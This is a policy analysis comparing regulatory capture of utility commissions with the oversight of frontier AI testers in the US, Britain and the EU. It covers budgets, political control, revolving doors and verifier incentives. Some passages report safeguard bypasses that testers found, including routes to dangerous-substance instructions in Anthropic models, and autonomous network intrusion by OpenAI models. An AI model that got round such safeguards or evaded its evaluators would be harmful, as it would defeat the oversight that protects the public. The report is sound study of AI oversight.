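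A State Senate report found in 2013 that the California commission's safety plans gave it no way to show whether its response to San Bruno had worked. In 2022, according to CalMatters, the state auditor found that the commission was still not thoroughly auditing work that utilities said they had done, and was not penalizing violations that its audits uncovered. In 2020 the commission had imposed a record $1.937 billion penalty on PG&E over wildfires. Both that penalty and the one for San Bruno came after people had died, so neither is evidence that routine inspections had improved.

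## The US testing center and the private evaluators

California's utility commission had strong powers over PG&E but used them too little before San Bruno, whereas the federal center that tests AI models has hardly any powers. It depends on developers to hand over their models, and its regular budget is $10 million a year. In 2026 it lost two directors, published less about its tests and came under closer White House direction. These events are better evidence of political control than of capture by AI companies. Private evaluators such as METR don't answer to the White House, but they too need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

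### Three names and no statute

The Commerce Department set up the center in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and no act of Congress sets out its duties. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute continued under the commerce secretary. The center lacks the legal protection that a state commission has. A commission's powers come from statute, so a governor who dislikes its work can't simply rewrite them.

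In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The name therefore doesn't mean the center tests only machines cleverer than people.

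The voluntary agreements continued after the center's first change of name. On May 5, 2026, the center announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model could do if someone got around them. In this respect the center is better placed than California's pipeline auditors, who mostly read PG&E's paperwork. But unlike PG&E, which had no right to refuse an audit, developers can refuse the center's tests.

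NIST also describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in the government, and expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Defending American developers abroad conflicts with looking for faults in their models, but this conflict isn't capture unless the companies brought it about. An administration that wants economic growth could have written the same mandate without any lobbying.

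### A smaller budget than Missouri's utility commission

The center's allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. It is also less than a third of the $33.2 million that Missouri's legislature let its utility commission spend for 2027.

Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure of about $15 million for the year. This includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Even with the loan, the center has less than half as much money as Missouri's commission.

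Taxpayers fund the center, so no developer can threaten to withhold a fee. But the center may still want to keep a developer happy so that the company doesn't withhold its next model.

There is little sign that AI companies have kept the center small to avoid scrutiny, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. OpenAI might sincerely want better testing, or it might expect a respected voluntary tester to weaken the case for compulsory rules. The request therefore doesn't show that the company wants a tough overseer.

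Congress has considered two proposals to strengthen the center. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A draft called the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

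Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the center to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote growth. The move would make the conflict of aims less direct but leave the center just as dependent on the White House.

### Political control and industry capture

Political control means that elected politicians or their aides decide whom an agency employs, what it works on or what it publishes. Some of this is legitimate, since voters elect the president but not the staff of a testing center. Such a decision is capture only if the industry's influence caused it.

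An agency can suffer from industry capture and political interference at once. FirstEnergy got much of what it wanted from the Ohio legislature by paying one of its leaders. But politicians can also favor an industry out of conviction, or punish one company for reasons of their own. Calling an event at the US testing center "capture" would therefore require some evidence that AI companies sought it, or at least that they gained from it and the politicians had no sufficient motive of their own.

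AI companies are also rivals. A decision that hurts Anthropic may help OpenAI, so it makes little sense to ask whether an event was good or bad for the industry as a whole.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

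Accounts differ on why Burns left. Mitchell reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided on a different direction, which explains little. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

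One could defend the removal as a guard against capture. Burns would have been responsible for testing the products of two former employers, and Heern's review found that regulators who come from an industry tend to favor it. Someone who had just left Anthropic might also have hoped to go back.

A safeguard against capture would normally apply to every developer, though. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but in the reports, only the Anthropic job is given as the problem. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July. The department could also have taken the milder step of keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic's models. If the Post's account is right, the removal looks like a political act against one company's former employee, and none of these accounts mentions a rival developer asking for it.

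The center may have lost some expertise in the change, as Florida's utility commission did when the state shook it up. Fall was a qualified scientific manager who had run science programs but not AI research.

### Decisions that bypassed the tests

By July the administration had put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the center was only marginally involved. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall received a technical briefing, but neither the test nor the briefing appears to have had much influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

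Part of this account rests on unnamed sources. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large backer of AI safety work, so its sympathies are probably with the center.

The government restricted a leading American company's best products, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of regulatory capture. Because business leaders were present, some companies may have gained a hearing at a competitor's expense, but nobody has shown that these leaders changed the result.

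Outsiders lack the kind of record that a rate case produces. In a rate case, a commission has to support its order with evidence, and the losing party can challenge the order in court. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), a group of senators asked the administration to explain what public process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models. In July, the administration had been working on a framework for voluntary model reviews, which it finished by August 1. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House planned to brief companies on the framework but would not comment on whether the public would see it.

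### Which test results the public can see

In May, within weeks of announcing the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The department gave no explanation.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect.

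Members of both parties objected. In a June letter, Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves (U.S. Senate, 2026). In August, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, gave Lutnick until September 1 to justify the blocked reports, the deleted web page and the changes of director (Khanna, 2026).

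The pause was partial. On July 17 the center published its findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model as capable overall as an OpenAI model from seven months earlier, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Later that month, the center and Britain published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

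NIST's list of the center's publications includes several such assessments of Chinese models. It does not appear to include one devoted to an American model since a joint test with Britain, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. So the public had stopped seeing such results for American models well before the June order.

This pattern suits American developers, because their Chinese competitors' faults are public while their own mostly aren't. It could be a mild form of capture, if the center withholds results so that companies will keep giving it access to their models. But there are other good explanations. The center can download a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's consent, while the results for an unreleased American model may contain trade secrets or instructions an attacker could use. The administration also specifically directed the center, in its AI Action Plan,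 to study Chinese models.

Under the same plan, the center was to publish, as appropriate, its findings on Chinese models' censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. Khanna cites reports that its latest assessments left these findings out. American AI companies had nothing obvious to gain from the omission, so political control seems a more likely explanation than industry influence, though the center may have had other priorities.

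The center has continued to publish guidance, so the Associated Press went too far when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling significant actions that AI agents take without being told to, including telling the government and sharing information with the public. On November 24 the center asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. The comment period ends on February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

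Guidance of this kind can improve other people's tests, but a legislator or customer can't learn from it whether a particular American model did badly in the government's own tests.

### Reporting to the White House

Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's letter, citing press reports, called the resignation a second ouster. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent replacement within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

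In early October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). On October 12 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

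ABC News described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, so it is unclear how the new reporting line works or whether the three officials had moved.

There is a reasonable case for bringing the center closer to the president. Its tests had little influence on what the government decided to do about Mythos, and officials who work near the president might be able to get the results considered. Supporters also think the added prominence could bring funding. Britain's institute has a similarly close link, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

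Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to suit the technology industry. The informality seems to me the worst feature, because an instruction given in conversation leaves no record for Congress or a court to examine.

California required companies to report private talks with commissioners about rate cases for much the same reason. The White House would get the coordination it wants at less risk if the center had a formal reporting line and a guarantee that it could publish its findings without clearance.

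The move is plainly an exercise of political control. Whether it also helps the industry depends on the White House, which so far has preferred to leave safety largely to the companies. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without saying how the government would check compliance. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, one of the Force's leaders, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. If the center answers to the White House, companies that want gentler testing need to persuade only one office. There is no public evidence that any of them asked for the change.

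### METR and its ties to the companies

Private evaluators could in principle supply the independent results that the center no longer publishes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to decide which evaluators the companies and the White House will accept.

METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, is a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own and what dangers follow. In 2026 it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers. That removes the most obvious problem with the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the polluting plants.

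METR has no legal right to inspect a company's unreleased models or internal records, so a developer that disliked one report could decline to cooperate with the next. This would do some damage to the developer's reputation, because people would notice that it had shut out a respected critic. It is hard to know how strongly that restrains companies, since the public rarely learns when a developer has chosen not to invite an evaluator.

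Critics focus on personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Critics also point to an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

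The reply about timing answers the most serious charge, that an investigator's spouse was on the board during the investigation, but it leaves out when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. Such ties are common because the community is small, but they can still do harm. METR could handle them as courts do, by disclosing them and keeping the people involved off the investigation.

Christiano's career is also the clearest example of a revolving door at the government's own center. He worked at OpenAI, later held the center's top safety post, and then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. As with the telecommunications commissioner whom Carpenter and Moss describe, these moves are compatible with capture but don't establish it. Nothing in these reports suggests that Christiano was lenient with OpenAI's models.

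Some critics object instead to METR's links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI. That worry might make an evaluator too alarmed, whereas having friends at OpenAI might make one too lenient. Checking METR's published findings against what the models later did would be more informative than examining its staff's personal connections.

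The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defense contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect matters such as how often a model writes insecure software. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would have strong reason to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a rival an unreleased product.

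OpenAI has proposed a system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. It is voluntary, like the White House framework. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but told Curi that "it's only based on their goodwill".

### What employees can tell an evaluator

An outside evaluator also depends on what a developer's employees are willing to tell it. A developer might, for example, fire a safety researcher over messages to an evaluator. The company could say the researcher passed on confidential information, while the researcher says keeping the evaluator informed was part of the job.

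Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that company policy forbids sharing. Without the messages and the policy, outsiders couldn't tell whether that had happened, or whether the company would have punished the same breach if the recipient had been less critical.

Either way, the remaining employees would have a new reason to be careful about what they told the evaluator, unless the company made clear what they were free to share. A utility in a rate case has to answer its opponents' written questions. AI evaluators would benefit from a similar right to written answers, along with legal protection for employees who answer honestly.

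### Who would choose a licensed verifier

Several proposals would give private evaluators an official role. In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state would license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that obtained it would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm the model caused.

The draft Great American AI Act would do something similar nationally, according to Transformer. The center would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and it would license and oversee the private auditors. The largest developers would need an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

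A license shows that a verifier is competent but leaves open who picks and pays the verifier for a particular model. If developers choose from a list and pay the verifier themselves, the arrangement resembles the one that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. SB 813 could make developers more tempted to choose lenient verifiers, because a certificate from one would bring the same legal protection as a certificate from a strict verifier.

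The threat of losing the license pushes the other way. Suppose that a verifier has three clients, each paying $5 million a year, and that any client whose model fails will leave. Failing a dangerous model costs the verifier $5 million a year. Passing it puts all $15 million at risk, but only if the licensing agency finds out. Honesty is the more profitable choice if:

chance of detection × $15 million > $5 million

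The chance of detection therefore has to exceed one in three. With equal fees, the threshold is always one divided by the number of clients. For a verifier with 50 clients it would be only 2%, but there aren't 50 companies building the most advanced models. Six signed up to the White House's voluntary accord, and even a verifier that worked for all six would need to face a chance of about 17%.

(The example leaves out professional pride, lawsuits and damage to the verifier's reputation, all of which would help.)

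The licensing agency would have to repeat many of the tests itself to reach such a detection rate. The federal draft would make the center that agency, and the center would need most of the proposed $100 million to repeat the tests well. With its present budget, it would probably have to accept the verifiers' reports largely unchecked, as California's commission did with PG&E's records.

A better arrangement would charge every large developer a compulsory fee, pay verifiers from the common fund and assign them to models at random. No verifier could then lose work by failing a model. But somebody would have to decide which verifiers were qualified, and an administration that removed a director over a past job at Anthropic could exclude verifiers for similar reasons. A separate board, like the one that awards Michigan's intervenor grants, could keep the list of qualified verifiers. Its members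 could serve fixed terms so that no single president appointed them all.

Random assignment also needs enough verifiers to choose from. If the rules excluded everyone with a recent job at a developer, a spouse on a developer's board or a link to effective altruism, very few qualified people might be left.

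## Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the regular budget of the US testing center, but it too can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to hold new models back from AISI, which had no legal power to obtain them. The EU AI Office can demand information and access to models, and can fine a developer that refuses, but its powers are new and it may not have enough staff to use them well. There is little sign that AI companies have captured either body.

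### From Downing Street to the Cabinet Office

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. He announced the institute that November. Jarrell thought that utilities helped create the state commissions to escape stricter city governments. The three executives may have influenced Sunak too, but the article doesn't suggest that they asked for a testing body without legal powers.

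The institute was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up that department's work and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI taskforce, whose aims include economic growth, and put the Cabinet Office in charge of getting the civil service to use AI. AISI therefore still answers to people who want AI to spread quickly, as the US center does in the Commerce Department. No statute protects AISI, so a prime minister can move it again or close it without asking Parliament to change the law.

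Taxpayers fund AISI. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, inferred from its ratio to the US center's $10 million. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), AISI can't match private companies' salaries but has still attracted leading technical staff. Some of them came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2024 to lead its research, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

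Leung also advised the prime minister on AI, and gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung remains at AISI as vice-chair and will also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, so the move is to a university rather than a developer.

Sunak made the best-known move to a developer, becoming a senior adviser to Anthropic after he left office. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs noted, in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, that he had been accountable for numerous decisions affecting the AI industry and had been the driving force behind the 2023 summit on AI safety. His later job is weak evidence about why he made those decisions, and it is no evidence about AISI's testers, whose pay gives them a more ordinary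 reason to want to work for a developer. A count of where testers go after leaving AISI, like Heern's for utility commissioners, would be more useful than a few famous examples.

### Company money for research grants

AI companies contribute to one of AISI's programs, the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its first backers in 2025, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026.

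OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget, and the grants go to outside researchers, so AISI could keep testing the companies' models if they stopped contributing. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may still avoid offending its backers, and AISI may not want to lose those backers. A compulsory charge like Missouri's assessment would avoid this problem.

What AISI needs most from the companies is their models.

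### Findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In April 2026 AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A developer might not mind such a warning much, because it also shows customers that the model is powerful.

In a June House of Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, before their public launch. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The member complained that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. It isn't clear from the exchange whether Anthropic had fixed those weaknesses first, but AISI could not have forced it to.

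On December 1 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The result is alarming, but OpenAI had already rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", as *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September. AISI said its result supported that rating. A finding that contradicted OpenAI would have been better evidence of AISI's independence.

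The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This may be AISI's most uncomfortable statement for the industry, because every leading developer relies on such methods.

Together these findings count against the idea that the companies control AISI. AISI's record also compares well with the recent record of the US center, whose published assessments of individual models have been about Chinese ones. But a tester that wanted to keep its access could publish some bad news and leave out the worst. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but outsiders can't check how many of those vulnerabilities it described publicly,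 or how frankly.

### What a developer can withdraw

The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on voluntary arrangements, such as the research memorandum with Google DeepMind described on its website. A company that dislikes a report can share its next model later or for fewer days.

A developer may never need to threaten to withdraw AISI's access. If AISI's staff expect a harsh report to cost them access, they have a reason to soften it, and there would be no email or payment for an investigator to find. Developers also have reasons to keep working with AISI, because it finds flaws they would want to fix and because shutting it out, like shutting out METR, would look bad. Both sides would lose something if the relationship ended, but AISI would lose more, since a developer can hire other testers and there are only a few developers at the frontier.

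In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to Jones, it was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed the most advanced models.

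US government involvement is a more likely explanation for this than punishment for AISI's earlier findings. Anthropic had made the model available only to American organizations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. AISI also tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, so it had not lost access to every American developer.

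The second interruption plainly came from Washington. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US officials had reviewed them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

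The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI could presumably have used the public versions of the models in the meantime, but any findings would have come too late to change what the companies released.

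Neither interruption is good evidence of industry capture, because OpenAI and Anthropic may well have preferred to keep sharing their models. But a body that relies on a company's goodwill is also vulnerable to anyone who can put pressure on that company, and for AISI that includes a foreign government.

### The debate over a British law

Ministers have long resisted giving AISI powers of its own. Asked about this in July 2025, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach, a medical regulator would check an AI tool used in hospitals. In April 2026, Narayan (2026) repeated the position in *Artificial Intelligence* and described AISI's role as building evidence about risks. When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a planned bill on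 regulation for growth (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Regulating at the point of use works well when the danger comes from a particular product, but less well when a model can help someone attack a computer network, because the attacker isn't a business that any regulator supervises.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. At an event in Parliament on September 7, speakers called for licenses for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI, as Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that month. In November another committee of MPs published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include:

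- no legal power to obtain models;
- no duty on companies to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's release;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The MPs praised AISI's work but noted that it is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and AISI disagree about a model's safety.

The committee's chair complained in a letter to AISI's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A minister, Kyle, had promised in 2025 to keep both houses of Parliament updated on the institute's work. A law could make those updates mandatory, which would help MPs notice if AISI became too lenient with developers or if ministers suppressed its findings.

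In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He has indicated that an international agreement on such principles should come before a British bill. This order has some merit, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. But negotiations may take years, and a principle about human control would not by itself give AISI the right to test anything.

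A British law could apply to foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in Britain. It would be most useful against a developer that wanted British customers but did not want its models tested there. It would probably not have secured Mythos 5.1 for testing, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain. A developer facing a British order and a conflicting White House request might also have delayed its British launch.

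Compulsion could also lead companies to hand over only what the law required, with lawyers present, instead of helping AISI's staff informally as they do now. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping the voluntary arrangements and giving AISI a legal power to use when those arrangements fail.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They point to Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, which other national institutes already use, and they want AISI to help British testing firms grow. The software seems safer, because AISI would have a reason to overlook the faults of British testing firms if it became responsible for their success.

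### The EU's compulsory powers

The European Union has already passed the kind of law the MPs want. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many tasks. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

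The Commission acts through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website, it can now request documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The rules apply wherever the developer is based, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit on fines is:

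Maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the limit would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A large company might accept even a €600 million fine to keep a very profitable model on sale, so the power to restrict sales matters more in the worst cases.

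Developers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce its most serious risks. The Commission says that in the year before enforcement began, the AI Office received information from these developers and held technical discussions with them about how to improve. Such talks can fix problems faster than a formal case, but they are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the office accepted answers because they were good or because they were convenient. California's utility commission accepted PG&E's flawed memo about shutoff valves in a similar setting.

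The AI Office will need experts who can find the faults in a developer's answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about the size of an average American utility commission. The EU's budget funds the office, rather than a charge on developers, so the office has to compete with other EU programs for money.

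The Commission does not appear to have announced any formal enforcement action under the new powers in their first four months. That is too short a time to conclude much, though California's record on pipelines shows that a regulator may leave its powers unused.

The Commission has been willing to confront a company over an AI product under another law. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

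EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, most of them until December 2027. The proposal tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Developers who want weaker supervision may still find it easier to lobby for changes to the law than to influence the office that enforces it.

### Drafting the 2025 code of practice

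The AI Act describes developers' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet them. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand people and organizations took part.

Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while other participants had far less opportunity to be heard. The Commission said it held the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to the developers, and it had promised to share minutes with the other participants.

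Developers know which tests are practical, and a code written without them could have demanded useless paperwork. But critics who read the minutes afterwards can't question a developer's claim while the experts are still deciding whether to believe it, whereas an intervenor in a rate case could. A small charity also can't spend as much time on successive drafts as a large developer's staff can.

Access alone doesn't show that the companies got a weaker code. A better test would compare the successive drafts with what each company had asked for, and check whether changes in the industry's favor had a good technical reason. Most of the relevant developers signed, which could mean that the code was reasonable or that it required little of them. Meta refused, complaining that the code went beyond the act, which suggests that at least one large company didn't get what it wanted.

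### The three bodies compared

| | US testing center | Britain's AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Department | The government | European Commission |
| Length of term | None fixed by law | None fixed by law | None fixed by law |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers; AI companies contribute to one grant program | EU budget |
| Rules on later jobs | Senior officials above a pay threshold can't contact their former agency on its business for a year | Civil servants may need permission for new jobs for up to two years | Officials must report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid some |
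| Duty to publish test results | None in law | None in law | No general duty |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, backed by fines |
| Formal place for outside critics | Public comments on some draft guidance | None in law | Independent scientific panel and an advisory forum |

All three have rules on the jobs staff take after leaving, but these were written for officials in general, not for people who test AI models. Like the state laws that Law and Long studied, they could also encourage specialists to leave sooner.

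The EU's scientific panel is the closest thing in the table to an intervenor. Its independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which gives the office a second source of information. But they can't cross-examine the developer, and the AI Act gives them no right to appeal if the office decides not to act.

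## Which utility findings carry over to AI

A finding about utility commissions applies to AI only if its cause is also present in AI. The finding about inspectors chosen by the firms they inspect carries over best, because AI developers largely decide which private evaluators see their models. A public advocate would be of little use until governments created hearings where the advocate could take part. The finding that prices differ between elected and appointed commissions hardly carries over. Research on AI shows that companies work hard to influence policy, but not how often they succeed at the public's expense.

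### Elected attorneys general

Besley and Coate's explanation for why prices are lower under elected commissioners depends on voters having a separate ballot for utility issues, but no AI regulator is elected. The nearest American equivalent to an elected AI regulator is the state attorney general, an elected office in most states. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

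Attorneys general also deal with crime, fraud and much else, so a vote for one is not a vote on AI. The lawsuit also doesn't show that elected officials are tougher on AI companies. Most attorneys general are elected, so most of any eight would be elected even if elections made no difference.

The subject of the lawsuit fits the theory better. Parents can see what a chatbot told their child, and may vote accordingly. Hardly anyone would notice that a state had kept a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Elected attorneys general are therefore probably a useful check on harms that voters can see, but a poor substitute for testing models for rare disasters. They also usually sue after the harm has happened. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which the US testing center can't do.

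### Campaign money on both sides

In Arizona's 2014 commission races, the press attributed most of the outside money to one utility. AI companies and their backers finance both sides of the fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that can accept unlimited donations, launched in 2025 to discourage regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, and it reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

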